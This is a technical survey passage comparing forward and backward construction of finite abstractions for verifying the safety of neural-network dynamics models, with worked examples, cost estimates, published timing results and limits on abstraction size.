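Backward errors shrink when a model expands distances, as x' = 2x does, but that model's trajectories soon leave any bounded domain. A model that expands everywhere and still maps D into itself has to fold D over, so different states share a successor and preimages split into separate pieces. For the network 1 − 2|x|, which folds this way, an error of 0.01 in an endpoint of U shrinks to about 0.00001 after ten steps back, but the preimage then consists of 1,024 intervals.

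## Building a finite abstraction from preimages

After many backward steps, an exact preimage can have too many pieces to handle, while a single enclosure can grow to cover almost the whole domain. A finite abstraction is a compromise that divides the domain into fixed cells and replaces each set with all the cells it intersects, so no set has more pieces than there are cells.

### One graph, by rows or by columns

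Let the cells C₁, …, C_N cover D without overlapping. The exact graph has an edge from Cᵢ to Cⱼ only if some state in Cᵢ has its successor in Cⱼ. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) allows an abstraction to have extra edges.

A forward construction takes each cell Cᵢ in turn, computes its image and draws an edge to every cell that the image meets. A backward construction takes each cell Cⱼ, computes its preimage and draws an edge from every cell that the preimage meets. The two tests are equivalent, just as the one-step checks on I and U were:

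f(Cᵢ) ∩ Cⱼ ≠ ∅ ⇔ Cᵢ ∩ f⁻¹(Cⱼ) ≠ ∅.

The transitions can be written as a table with a row for each source cell and a column for each target cell. The forward construction fills in this table by row, and the backward construction fills it in by column. With exact sets, both produce the same table, so the graphs can differ only because of approximation. The computational effort can differ only because of the order of work and how much of the table the proof requires. The same holds under a disturbance if the backward set is the may set.

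Neighbouring closed cells share a face, so cell boundaries need some care. In *Specification-aware Robustness Margins for Symbolic Controllers*, Ait Si, Girard and Saoud (2026) draw an edge even if the closed sets only touch, which can add extra edges but never misses one.

### Deleting edges with either test

Suppose a verifier provides outer approximations Fᵢ of the image f(Cᵢ) and Pⱼ of the preimage f⁻¹(Cⱼ). If some x in Cᵢ has its successor in Cⱼ, then f(x) lies in Fᵢ ∩ Cⱼ and x lies in Cᵢ ∩ Pⱼ. If either intersection is empty, no such x exists, and the analyst can delete the edge from Cᵢ to Cⱼ.

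In the small network f(x) = |x| − 1.5 with six cells of length 1, the exact graph has 12 edges. If the analyst encloses each preimage in a single interval, the backward test leaves 18 edges, six of them false. One false edge runs from [0, 1], which contains initial states, to [1, 2], which contains U. The forward test removes all six because interval bounds on each cell's image are exact.

The backward test can also delete an edge that the forward test keeps. Suppose the model rotates the state by 45° about the origin, the cells are squares of side 1, and the edge goes from [1, 2] × [0, 1] to [1, 2] × [2, 3]. The smallest upright box around the source cell's image is about [0, 1.41] × [0.71, 2.12], which overlaps the target cell, so the forward test keeps the edge. The smallest upright box around the target cell's preimage is about [2.12, 3.54] × [0, 1.41], which doesn't overlap the source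 cell, so the backward test deletes the edge.

For an invertible affine model with two state variables, the two box tests together delete every false edge. The image of a cell is a parallelogram, and any two disjoint parallelograms can be separated by a line parallel to a side of one of them. The forward test checks lines parallel to the sides of the target cell, and the backward test checks lines parallel to the sides of the image. With three or more state variables, a separating hyperplane parallel to a face may not exist, so some false edges can survive.

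An analyst can also give a verifier both cells, with Cᵢ as the input domain and Cⱼ as the output constraint, and try to prove that no x in Cᵢ maps into Cⱼ. INVPROP accepts this kind of problem. This joint check can settle edges that both box tests leave open, but each query covers only one pair of cells, so it makes sense to save it for edges that matter to the proof.

Every deletion needs a proof of this kind. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Peper, Kapadia et al., 2026) lists pruning without a certificate among four typical errors of inexperienced model-builders. Simulations alone are not enough unless the analyst accepts a statistical guarantee.

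### Predecessors on demand

A safety proof rarely needs the whole graph. Pappas (2003), in *Transition systems, temporal logic, refinement notions*, gives a backward search that starts with the unsafe set R and repeatedly adds the predecessors of R. It stops when R meets the initial set or when the predecessors add nothing new. On cells, the search computes preimages only when it needs them:

1. Mark every cell that meets U and put it in a queue.
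2. Take a cell from the queue and compute an outer approximation of its preimage.
3. Mark every unmarked cell that meets this approximation and add it to the queue.
4. Stop if a marked cell meets the initial set I, or if the queue is empty.

If the queue empties before any marked cell meets I, no trajectory from I enters U while staying in D, for the same reason as when the exact recursion stops. If a marked cell meets I, the result is undecided, because the path from that cell to U may consist of transitions that no single trajectory can follow.

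Each cell enters the queue at most once, so the search always ends. The recursion on exact sets may never end, as in the example x' = 2x on [−1, 1] with U = [0.5, 0.6]. With eight cells of length 0.25, each including its left endpoint, the search starts from [0.5, 0.75] and marks [0.25, 0.5], then [0, 0.25]. The preimage of [0, 0.25] is [0, 0.125], which adds no new cell, so the search ends after three preimages. It gives a false alarm at the state 0, which lies in a marked cell but never moves.

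If trajectories can leave D, the graph needs a node for everything outside D. Ait Si and colleagues add one and draw edges from it to all nodes, because they make no assumption about what happens there. A backward search therefore marks the outside node in its first step and then has to compute which cells can leave D.

### The six-cell example

The small network has the initial set I = [−1, 1] and the unsafe region U = [1.25, 1.5]. An endpoint shared by two cells belongs to the cell nearer 0, and 0 belongs to [0, 1]. Otherwise the cell [1, 2], which contains U, would also contain the initial state x = 1, causing a false alarm before the search began.

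The full forward graph takes six image computations, one for each cell:

| Source cells | Image of each | Edges to |
|---|---|---|
| [−3, −2] and [2, 3] | [0.5, 1.5] | [0, 1] and [1, 2] |
| [−2, −1] and [1, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−1, 0] and [0, 1] |
| [−1, 0] and [0, 1] | [−1.5, −0.5] | [−2, −1] and [−1, 0] |

The backward search starts from [1, 2], the only cell that meets U, and takes three preimages:

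| Target cell | Preimage in D | Newly marked cells |
|---|---|---|
| [1, 2] | [−3, −2.5] ∪ [2.5, 3] | [−3, −2] and [2, 3] |
| [2, 3] | Empty | None |
| [−3, −2] | Empty | None |

The marked cells are [−3, −2], [1, 2] and [2, 3]. None of them contains an initial state, so the system is safe for all time.

A forward search that computes images on demand takes three computations, the same number as the backward search. It starts with [−1, 0] and [0, 1], whose images add the cell [−2, −1]. The image of [−2, −1] adds nothing new, so the search ends without reaching [1, 2].

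An analyst can search backward from U without building the graph backward. This involves building the full forward graph and reversing its edges, which still requires computing all six images.

The backward search depends on tight preimage enclosures. If the verifier encloses the preimage of [1, 2] in a single interval, the search marks all six cells after one computation and fails, unless the analyst splits D at 0.

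Even with exact preimages, the marked cells cover half of D, although only an eighth of D lies in U or leads to it. If the system started in [2, 2.2], the search would raise a false alarm. Those states move to between 0.5 and 0.7 and never enter U, but they share the cell [2, 3] with states that do. To remove the alarm, the analyst has to divide that cell.

### Cutting cells along preimage boundaries

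The preimages themselves show where to cut. The bisimulation algorithm starts with a coarse partition in which every cell lies either inside U or outside it, and repeats one step:

- While there are cells P and Q such that P ∩ f⁻¹(Q) is neither empty nor the whole of P, replace P with the two cells P ∩ f⁻¹(Q) and P \ f⁻¹(Q).

When the loop ends, for any cells P and Q, either all states in P move to Q or none do. The graph is then a bisimulation of the model, meaning that every path in the graph matches a trajectory of the model and every trajectory matches a path. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* calls such abstractions complete, rather than just sound. With a complete abstraction, a failed proof means that the model violates the property.

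For the small network, the loop starts with two cells, U and the rest of D.

1. The preimage of U is [−3, −2.75] ∪ [2.75, 3]. It covers part of the second cell, so the loop cuts that cell into this set, B, and the remainder, R.
2. The preimage of B is empty, and the preimage of R is everything except B. Neither cuts a cell, so the loop ends.

The result has three cells and three edges: B leads to U, U leads to R, and R leads only to itself. I lies in R, so the system is safe for all time. It would also be safe for all time if it started in [2, 2.2]. This graph is smaller than the six-cell one and has no false alarms, although B consists of two separate intervals.

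The loop may never end if the state space is infinite. If it does end, each backward reachable set Bₖ is a union of cells, because the preimage of any union of cells is again a union of cells. A finite partition has only finitely many unions, so the loop cannot end if the sets Bₖ are all different. They are all different for x' = 2x above and for x' = 1 − 2|x|, where Bₖ has 2ᵏ pieces. The second map needs only two relus, so even a network that small can keep the loop from ending.

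Pappas shows the same problem in a continuous-time linear system whose trajectories spiral outward. The partition consists of the horizontal axis from 0 to 4, the horizontal axis from −4 to 0, and the rest of the plane. Each half turn multiplies the distance from the origin by about 1.87. A state on one segment therefore reaches the other only if it starts within 2.13 of the origin, so the segments must be cut there. It reaches the part of the other segment within 2.13 only if it starts within 1.14, which requires another cut, and each new cut requires a further one in the same way.

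Preimage refinement is guaranteed to terminate only for special classes of system. *Discrete Abstractions of Hybrid Systems* (Henzinger and Lafferriere, 2000) surveys systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches, and divides the classes that permit exact discrete abstractions into those with restricted continuous dynamics and those with restricted discrete dynamics. Ordinary training imposes neither restriction on a neural network.

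For stable systems, there is another way to ensure that refinement terminates. *Formal Abstraction of Linear Systems via Polyhedral Lyapunov Functions* (2012) uses a Lyapunov function, which decreases along every trajectory, to divide the domain into layers around the equilibrium. The algorithm treats a small region around the equilibrium as one state and works outward, computing preimages one layer at a time. Because it never splits the central region, it finishes in finite time. *Finite Bisimulations for Switched Linear Systems* (2012) extends the method to systems that switch between several linear maps.

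ReLU networks belong to the wider class of piecewise affine systems. *Symbolic Models and Control of Discrete-Time Piecewise Affine Systems* (2012) gives a splitting recursion for this class but reports that the recursion may fail to find an exact bisimulation even when one exists.

### Stopping early and cutting approximately

An analyst can stop the loop at any time and use the current cells, but the right edges then depend on what the abstraction is for. To design a controller, Wagenmaker and Ozay, in *A Bisimulation-like Algorithm for Abstracting Control Systems*, draw an edge from P to Q only if every state in P has a successor in Q, so that the controller can always take the transition. To verify that something bad cannot happen, they draw the edge if at least one state in P has a successor in Q. The two rules give the same edges only if the loop has run to completion.

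The controller's rule is unsound for safety proofs. In the six-cell example, every image overlaps two cells, so no cell lies entirely inside the preimage of another. The rule would therefore produce a graph with no edges, which would appear to prove that no state outside U ever reaches it.

Wagenmaker and Ozay also propose an alternative that avoids the difference P \ f⁻¹(Q), which is often not convex even if both sets are. Their algorithm keeps P and adds P ∩ f⁻¹(Q) as a further, overlapping cell. It ends whenever the standard algorithm does, and can also end when no finite bisimulation exists. The resulting graph has the same infinite sequences of labels (such as "in U" or "outside U") as the original system, which is enough to answer a safety question.

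The convexity guarantee is for linear systems. The preimage of a convex cell under a ReLU network is generally a union of polytopes, so an analyst would have to add each polytope as a separate cell.

Exact preimages are infeasible to compute for larger networks, but the analyst can cut along approximate ones, because any choice of cells is sound as long as the edges are. Given inner and outer approximations of f⁻¹(Q), the analyst divides P into the states inside the inner set, the states outside the outer set, and the band between the two sets. The inner part and the band get an edge to Q. The split-and-classify loop divides boxes for one fixed target, whereas this procedure has to repeat for every new cell it creates.

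### Actions that exist only inside a backward set

So far, each edge has represented a possible transition. If the controller has not been designed yet, a backward set can instead determine which choices the controller has in each cell.

Badings, Abate and colleagues introduced this idea for linear systems with random noise in *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (2021). They define one abstract action for each cell, with the cell's centre d as its target. Taking the action means choosing an input u that would bring the next state exactly to d if there were no noise. The action is available in cell Cᵢ if and only if Cᵢ lies entirely inside the backreachable set of d.

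The abstraction can include an action in a cell only if the action's backward set contains the whole cell, not just part of it, because the controller must be able to take the action from any state in the cell. The backward set therefore needs an inner approximation instead of an outer one. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025) point out in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that any inner approximation keeps the abstraction correct, though it may remove actions that the controller could have used. An outer approximation could add actions that the controller can't take from every state in the cell.

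Noise then moves the state away from the target. With a point target, the distribution of the next state is the same from every cell where the action exists, so the analyst computes it only once per action. The result is a Markov decision process, a graph in which each action leads to several cells with given probabilities. If the noise distribution is known only through samples, the probabilities become intervals. The controller that does best against the worst probabilities in those intervals gives a lower bound on the real system's chance of reaching its goal safely.

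When each action targets a single point, the backward set can be too thin to contain any cell. The journal version, *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (2023), describes a case in which this set is a line segment in the plane, so no actions exist. The double integrator has the same problem, because one acceleration cannot set both position and velocity. Treating two time steps as one gives two inputs and turns the segment into a parallelogram.

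In later work, *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) applies the containment rule to target sets and to models with uncertain parameters, and *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) uses sets of reference points. Each action adds transitions to the graph, so having too many is also a problem. *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2024) restricts the inputs around a stabilising controller, which shrinks the backward sets and can reduce the number of actions in each cell.

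The target's size matters because the backward set of a single point can be too small to contain a cell. For the small network with an action, f(x, u) = |x| − 1.5 + u with u between −0.1 and 0.1, the backward set of 0.5, the centre of [0, 1], consists of [1.9, 2.1] and its mirror image [−2.1, −1.9]. No cell of length 1 fits inside this set, and the same holds for the other centres.

Nazeri and colleagues instead scale the target cell about its centre, by a factor up to a chosen limit. Scaling [0, 1] by 1.8 gives [−0.4, 1.4], and the action then exists in [2, 3]. A smaller factor would not work, because even the input −0.1 brings the state 3 down only to 1.4. Enlarging the target widens the probability intervals, because the noise can then start from any point in the larger target.

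The method proves containment from simulations and a bound on how fast f changes. For example, the sample x = 2.5, u = −0.1 has successor 0.9, which is 0.5 from the nearest edge of the target. Since f changes by at most 1 per unit of x, every state within 0.5 of 2.5, which is the whole cell [2, 3], also moves into the target under the same input. If one sample isn't enough, the method divides the cell into small boxes and looks for a sample that covers each one.

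### Use on learned dynamics models

None of the works describing these three constructions applies one to a neural network that predicts the next state. Badings and colleagues' first versions require linear dynamics. Nazeri and colleagues test their nonlinear version on a pendulum, an oscillator and a car-parking problem, all simulated from formulas, and note that the amount of data it needs limits it to systems with few state variables.

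The closest application is by Vincent and Schwager, who compute exact preimages through learned models but don't build a graph of cells from them. For the van der Pol model, they start from a small set in which every trajectory settles at the resting point, then take preimages repeatedly to get a larger region with the same property. For the motor-driven pendulum, they compute a set in which some choice of torque can hold the state indefinitely. RPM does produce a graph as it goes from region to region, but its edges join regions that share a face, not regions that a trajectory can move between.

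Computing predecessors on demand would be the easiest of the three to carry over, because any method that encloses a preimage can supply step 2 of the search. Cutting cells would work with RPM's exact preimages on models with two or three state variables, though the example 1 − 2|x| shows that the loop isn't guaranteed to end.

Determining which actions are available requires a model that takes the action as an input, and an inner approximation of the model's backward sets. Nazeri and colleagues' construction could supply the inner approximation. It needs only samples of f, which a network provides with little compute, and a bound on the network's slopes, which a verifier can compute. They assume that f is differentiable, but a ReLU network is not differentiable at the boundaries between its affine pieces. The same proof still holds because the network is continuous, so slope bounds that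 hold on every piece also limit how far its output can change across several pieces.

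## When backward construction is tighter or cheaper than forward construction

With exact sets, the forward and backward constructions produce the same graph. In practice, they differ in how many boxes of states the verifier has to process, which determines how much computation is needed, and in how large those boxes are, which determines how tight the bounds are.

### A cost model

Let the domain D be a cube with side L in n state variables, cut into cells with side h. The number of cells is

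N = (L/h)ⁿ.

We measure computation by the number of image bounds, where an image bound is one run of bound propagation that encloses the successors of all states in a box. Building the whole graph forward takes one image bound per cell, or N in total. A forward search from the initial set I takes one for each cell it reaches.

A backward search can use the discard and split steps of the split-and-classify loop, starting from D and marking the boxes that survive down to the size of a single cell. Each split adds two boxes, so a search with S splits processes 2S + 1 boxes. If it can't discard any box larger than a cell, it processes 2N − 1. Backward search therefore takes at most about twice as much computation as building the whole forward graph, and it saves work only by discarding large boxes early.

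An image bound does not depend on the target, so a program that stores the bounds for every box can reuse them for the next marked cell with only a quick comparison. Methods such as INVPROP use the target while computing the bounds, so their results hold for one target only.

### Four state variables and 50 cells a side

With n = 4 and L/h = 50, there are 6.25 million cells. Suppose that 1% of them (62,500) can lead to the unsafe region U and that the image bounds are exact, so the search splits a box only if it contains one of these cells.

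A splitting tree that ends in 62,500 marked cells needs at least 62,499 splits, so the search processes at least 124,999 boxes. The count is close to this minimum when the marked cells form one compact block and is highest when they are scattered across D. Six halvings per coordinate are enough to reach any cell, so the tree has at most 24 levels of splits. Level k contains at most 2ᵏ boxes, of which at most 62,500 contain a marked cell and need splitting. Summing over the levels gives at most 566,000 splits and about 1.13 million boxes.

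| Method | Image bounds | Share of the whole graph |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph, built forward | 6,250,000 | 100% |
| Search from I, reaching half of the cells | 3,125,000 | 50% |
| Search from I, reaching 5% of the cells | 312,500 | 5% |
| Search from U, marked cells scattered | Up to 1,130,000 | Up to 18% |
| Search from U, marked cells in one block | At least 125,000 | At least 2% |

The backward search thus computes between 2 and 18 image bounds per marked cell, while the forward search computes one per reached cell. In this example, searching from U needs fewer image bounds if the states reachable from I fill more than a threshold of 2% to 18% of the domain, which depends on the shape of the backward set.

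These figures are for a program that stores its image bounds. If the program instead restarts from D for every marked cell, each cell with a predecessor requires at least 41 boxes, and the total exceeds 2.5 million.

In practice, image bounds are loose over large boxes. If the bounds rule out nothing until D has been cut into 8 parts per coordinate, the search processes 8,191 boxes before it discards any, which hardly matters. With 16 parts the figure is 131,071, which doubles the best-case total. With 32 parts it is 2.1 million, more than the total for the scattered case. The amount of work saved therefore depends on whether the bounds become useful while the boxes are still several cells wide. For a model that predicts the change of state, the search can skip much of this early work by starting from the neighbourhood of U.

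Building the whole graph forward may also be feasible with four state variables. Peper and colleagues built a forward abstraction of a simple car with three state variables and 216,000 cells. It took 9.1 seconds with box-shaped image bounds and 162 seconds with polytopes. At the same speed per cell, 6.25 million cells would take about 4 minutes with boxes and 78 minutes with polytopes. Bounding a network would take longer than bounding the car's known equations.

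### Relaxing over a cell and relaxing over the whole domain

The forward construction relaxes the network over one small cell at a time, while a backward query starts by relaxing it over all of D, which gives a looser relaxation.

Splitting the domain quickly tightens the bounds for the small network f(x) = |x| − 1.5. Over D = [−3, 3], the upper bound is 1.5 everywhere, which is 3 too high at x = 0. If D is split into five cells of length 1.2, each neuron is either always active or always inactive within each of the four outer cells, so the bounds there are exact. In the middle cell, [−0.6, 0.6], the upper bound is −0.9, which is 0.6 too high at x = 0. The total area between the upper bound and the function falls from 9 to 0.36, a factor of 25.

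Dividing D into k cells per side makes the relaxation error over each cell about k² times smaller than over D, because two effects multiply. Making a box k times narrower shrinks each triangle by a factor of k and leaves about 1/k as many neurons undecided, since fewer of the boundaries where a neuron switches cross the box. With 50 cells per side, the error over a cell would be about 2,500 times smaller. This estimate suits a network with one hidden layer whose boundaries are spread evenly. Deeper networks can deviate from it, although they too have fewer undecided neurons over smaller boxes.

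A single backward query over D is usually much looser than a set of forward bounds over cells. Once splitting has reduced the boxes to cells, both directions test whether f can map a point of a cell C into the target. The forward test encloses f(C) and checks whether the enclosure meets the target. The backward test bounds Hf(x) + d over C, where Hy + d ≤ 0 describes the target, and checks whether every entry's lower bound is at most zero. If the target is an axis-aligned box, both tests use the same bounds on the same coordinates.

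The forward and backward tests differ when U has slanted sides. Let f(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, 0.5 − x₁), let C be the square from 0 to 1 in both coordinates, and let U be the states with y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1. The box around the image of C runs from 0 to 1 in the first coordinate and from −0.5 to 0.5 in the second. Its corner (1, 0.5) lies in U, so the forward test keeps the edge from C to U. The backward test bounds y₁ + y₂ directly and deletes the edge because the sum is always 0.5. This advantage is limited to edges into U, since the other targets are axis-aligned cells.

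For the car, Peper and colleagues' box method produced 9.6 successors per cell on average, so checking every edge with a joint query on its source and target cells would take about 2.1 million queries. A backward search needs these queries only for edges that lead into marked cells.

The same experiment suggests that tighter edges are not always worth the extra computation. Sampling records only transitions that really occur, so it never adds a false edge, though it can miss a rare true one. It found 6.7 successors per cell, compared with 8.7 for polytopes and 9.6 for boxes, so up to 30% of the box method's edges may be false. Of the cells that truly satisfy the property, the abstraction verified 21.7% with boxes, 22.0% with polytopes and 27.1% with sampling. Removing all the false edges would therefore have helped little at this resolution, and most of the loss came from grouping states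 into cells. Part of this loss is specific to the property, which also requires the car to reach a goal. A cell with an edge to itself blocks a proof that the car reaches the goal, because a path could stay in that cell forever, but it does not block a proof that the car avoids something.

### Conditions that favour each direction

A small unsafe region favours the backward direction only if few states lead to it. If no states lead to U, and dividing each coordinate of D into 8 parts is enough for the bounds to show this, the proof takes about 8,200 image bounds. Unsafe regions can also surround the domain, as when a vehicle must not leave its lane. In the example with four state variables, the outermost layer of cells alone contains 942,000 cells, or 15% of D. A backward search has to mark all of them at the start, so a forward search from a small initial set is likely to take less computation.

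Backward construction has the advantage when the initial set is large or unknown. If the system may start anywhere, the forward search must cover the whole graph, while the computation needed for the backward search does not depend on the initial set. The backward result is also more useful, because every unmarked cell is a safe place to start. If a robot starts each task from a different position, its operator can look up the new position without further computation.

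The whole forward graph is the better choice for checking many properties on one model, because an analyst builds it once and can use it for every initial set and every unsafe region. Separate backward searches compute 125,000 to 1.13 million image bounds per unsafe region, so they need more bounds in total than the whole graph after somewhere between 6 and 50 regions, or later if they share stored bounds. The whole graph also supports properties that are not about a single region, such as visiting one place before another. Each check on the graph still takes time. Peper and colleagues needed 7.4 seconds to check the car's property on a graph that took 9.1 seconds to build. Reuse should help more for a large network, where computing the bounds takes most of the time.

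Contracting dynamics usually favour the forward direction because both errors and the sets themselves grow backward. Suppose a model with four state variables halves every coordinate at each step. Each backward step then multiplies the volume of a set by 16, as long as the set stays inside D. A cube around the resting point that fills 0.01% of D grows to 0.16%, 2.6% and 41% of D in three backward steps. Forward images shrink by the same factor, so a search from I soon stops finding new cells.

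The location of U can reverse this. If D runs from −1 to 1 in every coordinate, no successor has a coordinate above 0.5, so an unsafe region beyond 0.5 has an empty preimage and the backward search ends after one step. In a contracting model, backward search takes a lot of computation for regions near the place where trajectories settle, but can take very little for regions elsewhere.

When the dynamics are expanding and fold D onto itself, backward construction has the advantage, but only for short horizons. Under f(x) = 1 − 2|x| on [−1, 1], each forward step doubles the length of an interval unless the interval contains 0, where the map folds, and even a single initial cell soon spreads over the whole domain. Each backward step preserves the total length of the set, so the tube for three steps is at most four times as long as U.

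This advantage shrinks as the horizon grows. After five steps back, the set has 32 pieces, which can touch more than half the cells in a 50-cell grid. Over an unlimited horizon, almost every state eventually enters any given interval, so a search from U marks the entire domain.

Forward and backward construction both take more computation as the number of state variables grows. With six variables and 50 cells a side, the whole graph has 15.6 billion cells. A backward set that is a cube with side 0.32 L fills 1% of D with four variables and 0.1% with six, but the number of cells in it rises from about 62,500 to about 15.6 million. With n variables, a backward search confined to such a cube covers about 16ⁿ cells instead of 50ⁿ, which is far fewer but still grows exponentially with n.

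Methods that don't use a grid can scale to much larger systems. Mitchell reported in 2007 that forward methods moving a set along with the dynamics had handled hundreds of state variables, while grid methods, usually described as backward, had not gone much beyond four. This gap has more to do with how the methods represent sets than with the direction in which they run.

Forward construction suits time-varying models better. Mitchell points out that a backward set for such a model contains the states that reach the target at one given time, whereas safety requirements rarely specify when a failure would happen. Treating time as another state variable removes the problem but adds a dimension to the grid.

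Both forward and backward construction take more computation when the actions are not fixed by a policy. With two action variables cut into 10 intervals each, every state cell needs 100 image bounds, and the whole graph in the example needs 625 million. Proving safety against every action takes only one bound per cell over the full action range, or 6.25 million in total, but each bound is looser because it covers a wider range of inputs. A backward search splits boxes of states and actions together and discards the combinations that cannot reach U, which helps if only a few of them can. It still has to mark the whole backreachable set, which is larger than the set for a fixed policy.

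An analyst needs to keep the actions separate and go backward through the graph to determine whether a controller can avoid U, since only the minimal backward tube shows this. The graph's edges can come from a forward construction. Dividing the actions into cells may be unnecessary for one class of stochastic abstractions, according to earlier work that Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer cite.

### Measured times for a combined strategy

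The closest measurements come from neural feedback loops, where Akinwande and colleagues compared a purely forward analysis with FaBRIC, which combines forward and backward analysis. The forward analysis is an earlier method by three of the same researchers, which they consider the state of the art among methods of its kind. It computes boxes of reachable states rather than a graph of cells.

FaBRIC divides a horizon of T steps into F forward steps from the initial set and B backward steps from the target. To prove that the system avoids the unsafe region, two conditions must hold:

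- None of the forward sets up to step F intersects the unsafe region.
- The forward set at step F does not intersect the outer approximation of the states that may enter the unsafe region within the remaining B steps.

Proving that the system reaches its goal requires the forward set at step F to lie inside an inner approximation of the states that must reach the goal.

Akinwande and colleagues use forward steps for at least three quarters of the horizon. They expect a backward step to take more computation because the backward problem contains the forward one. Both steps encode the dynamics and the policy, and a forward step then finds the extreme values of the next state. A backward step also requires the next state to lie in the target, and it finds the extreme values of the current state. The current state can initially be anywhere in D, whereas a forward step starts from the smaller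 set reached so far. Goal properties require still more computation, because each candidate inner set has to pass a forward check.

The horizons were 15 forward and 5 backward steps for the cart TORA, 47 and 3 for the car Unicycle, and 8 and 2 for the rotating aircraft Attitude. The table gives times in seconds. One forward run settles both properties, but FaBRIC needs a separate run for each, so the last column compares the sum of its two run times with the forward time.

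| System and policy size | Forward only | FaBRIC, goal | FaBRIC, avoidance | FaBRIC, both properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 8.7 times slower |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 7.6 times slower |
| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 7.8 times slower |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 2.3 times faster |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 2.2 times faster |
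| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 3.7 times faster |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 1.8 times slower |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 1.9 times slower |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 2.1 times slower |

For a single property, FaBRIC was up to 7.6 times faster on Unicycle. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for avoidance but up to 1.5 times slower for reaching the goal. An analyst checking only safety would therefore save time on both of the harder systems. The sum in the last column may overstate FaBRIC's running time for both properties, because a program could run the forward steps once and use the results for both.

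FaBRIC's time savings on Unicycle seem to come from replacing three slow forward steps, not from backward steps being fast in general. It finished 47 forward steps and 3 backward steps in less than 300 seconds. If those 47 steps took as long in the forward-only run, that run spent about 1,000 of its 1,303 seconds on the last three steps. A likely cause is that the forward analysis solves steps jointly in blocks of up to ten, and the final steps of a block take the longest. FaBRIC shortened the last block from ten steps to seven. Dividing the forward run into shorter blocks might have saved some of the same time, but the sets would have been looser.

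As expected, backward steps take longer than forward steps on some of the systems. The refined outer approximation for the small TORA policy took about 1 second per backward step, compared with an average of 0.1 seconds per forward step. For the small Attitude policy, however, backward steps averaged 233 seconds and forward steps 698. Times vary widely between steps, and these averages exclude the inner approximations that goal properties need. Still, they show that the contents of the optimisation problem alone do not determine which direction is faster.

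A learned dynamics model would have two opposing effects on this comparison. It has no known equations to enclose, and enclosing them is a large part of the work in these experiments. But its network has to cover the system's whole behaviour, so it may be larger than a policy network. Neither Akinwande and colleagues nor Peper and colleagues time forward and backward construction on such a model.

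### Limits on the size of any abstraction

Neither forward nor backward construction can make an abstraction both small and accurate everywhere. In December 2025, Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer treated abstraction as lossy compression and proved a lower bound on the number of cells that any abstraction needs for a given accuracy. The system starts from a random state, the abstraction records only which cell contains that state, and its graph gives all the paths that begin in that cell. The error is the largest squared distance between the true trajectory and any sequence of states that fits one of those paths, divided by the length of the trajectory. E is the average of this error over the random starting state.

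Their result implies that an abstraction with average error at most E has at least

(C/E)^(n/2)

cells, where C depends on the model, the length of the trajectories and the number of state variables n. Since E is a squared distance, halving the typical distance between true and abstract trajectories divides E by 4 and multiplies the limit by 2ⁿ. That is a factor of 16 with four state variables and 64 with six. A uniform grid grows at the same rate when its cells become half as wide. Better-shaped cells can therefore reduce the constant, but they cannot remove the exponential growth.

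The constant is larger for models that stretch the distances between states. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer calculated the exact minimum error for the map that doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Holding the typical deviation below 0.1 takes between 48 and 64 cells for trajectories of 5 states, and between 1,024 and 1,536 for trajectories of 10 states. For stable models, by contrast, nested layers around the resting point can make the average error over a very long trajectory as small as desired, because the trajectory spends nearly all its time in the innermost layer.

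They also tested uniform grids on a nonlinear system with three state variables, using interval arithmetic to build the edges forward. The average error was about 100 times the theoretical minimum. By the formula above, an abstraction that attained the minimum would need one-thousandth as many cells for the same error. It is unclear how much of this gap can be closed, since the minimum may not be attainable. False edges and uniform cells may each account for part of the gap.

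The limit holds for any finite family of sets that covers all the model's trajectories. The proof relies on counting the sets, not on how they were computed, so an abstraction built backward from preimages faces the same limit as one built forward from images. The result covers deterministic models that have no free actions and map their domain into itself. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer leave the extension to controlled systems for future work.

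The limit concerns average accuracy over the whole domain, which a proof about one unsafe region does not need. In an extreme example, the three-cell graph that the bisimulation algorithm builds for the small network gives no false alarms but describes trajectories poorly, because a path that starts in the large safe cell could be anywhere in that cell at every later step. Cutting cells along preimages of U adds detail only where it affects the proof, so it can use far fewer cells than accuracy everywhere would require.

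However, finding where to split cells can take longer than building a finer grid. Peper and colleagues refined the abstraction of a linear system with two state variables by splitting cells along false counterexamples, which are paths in the graph that violate the property but match no real trajectory. The initial grid of 10,000 cells took 0.14 seconds to build. Refinement took 113 minutes to add about 1,500 cells and raised the share of correctly verified cells from 93.1% to 94.5%.

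## What a backward set in the model says about the real system

The guarantees in the previous sections apply to the network f, but the real system may behave differently. A backward set computed for f is valid for the real system only if the analyst can bound f's prediction error.

### The enlargement rule

Let r(x) be the state that the real system reaches one step after x. Suppose that f(x) and r(x) differ by at most e in every coordinate, for every x in the operating domain D. Let U + e be the set of all points within e of the unsafe region U, again coordinate by coordinate. If r(x) lies in U, then f(x) lies in U + e, so

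{x in D : r(x) ∈ U} ⊆ f⁻¹(U + e).

If the model f predicts each coordinate of the real system's next state to within e, any outer approximation of f⁻¹(U + e) also encloses the real system's preimage of U. When U is the polyhedron Hy + d ≤ 0, the analyst only has to relax each inequality by e times the sum of the absolute values in its row of H, and can then use the methods for computing preimages unchanged.

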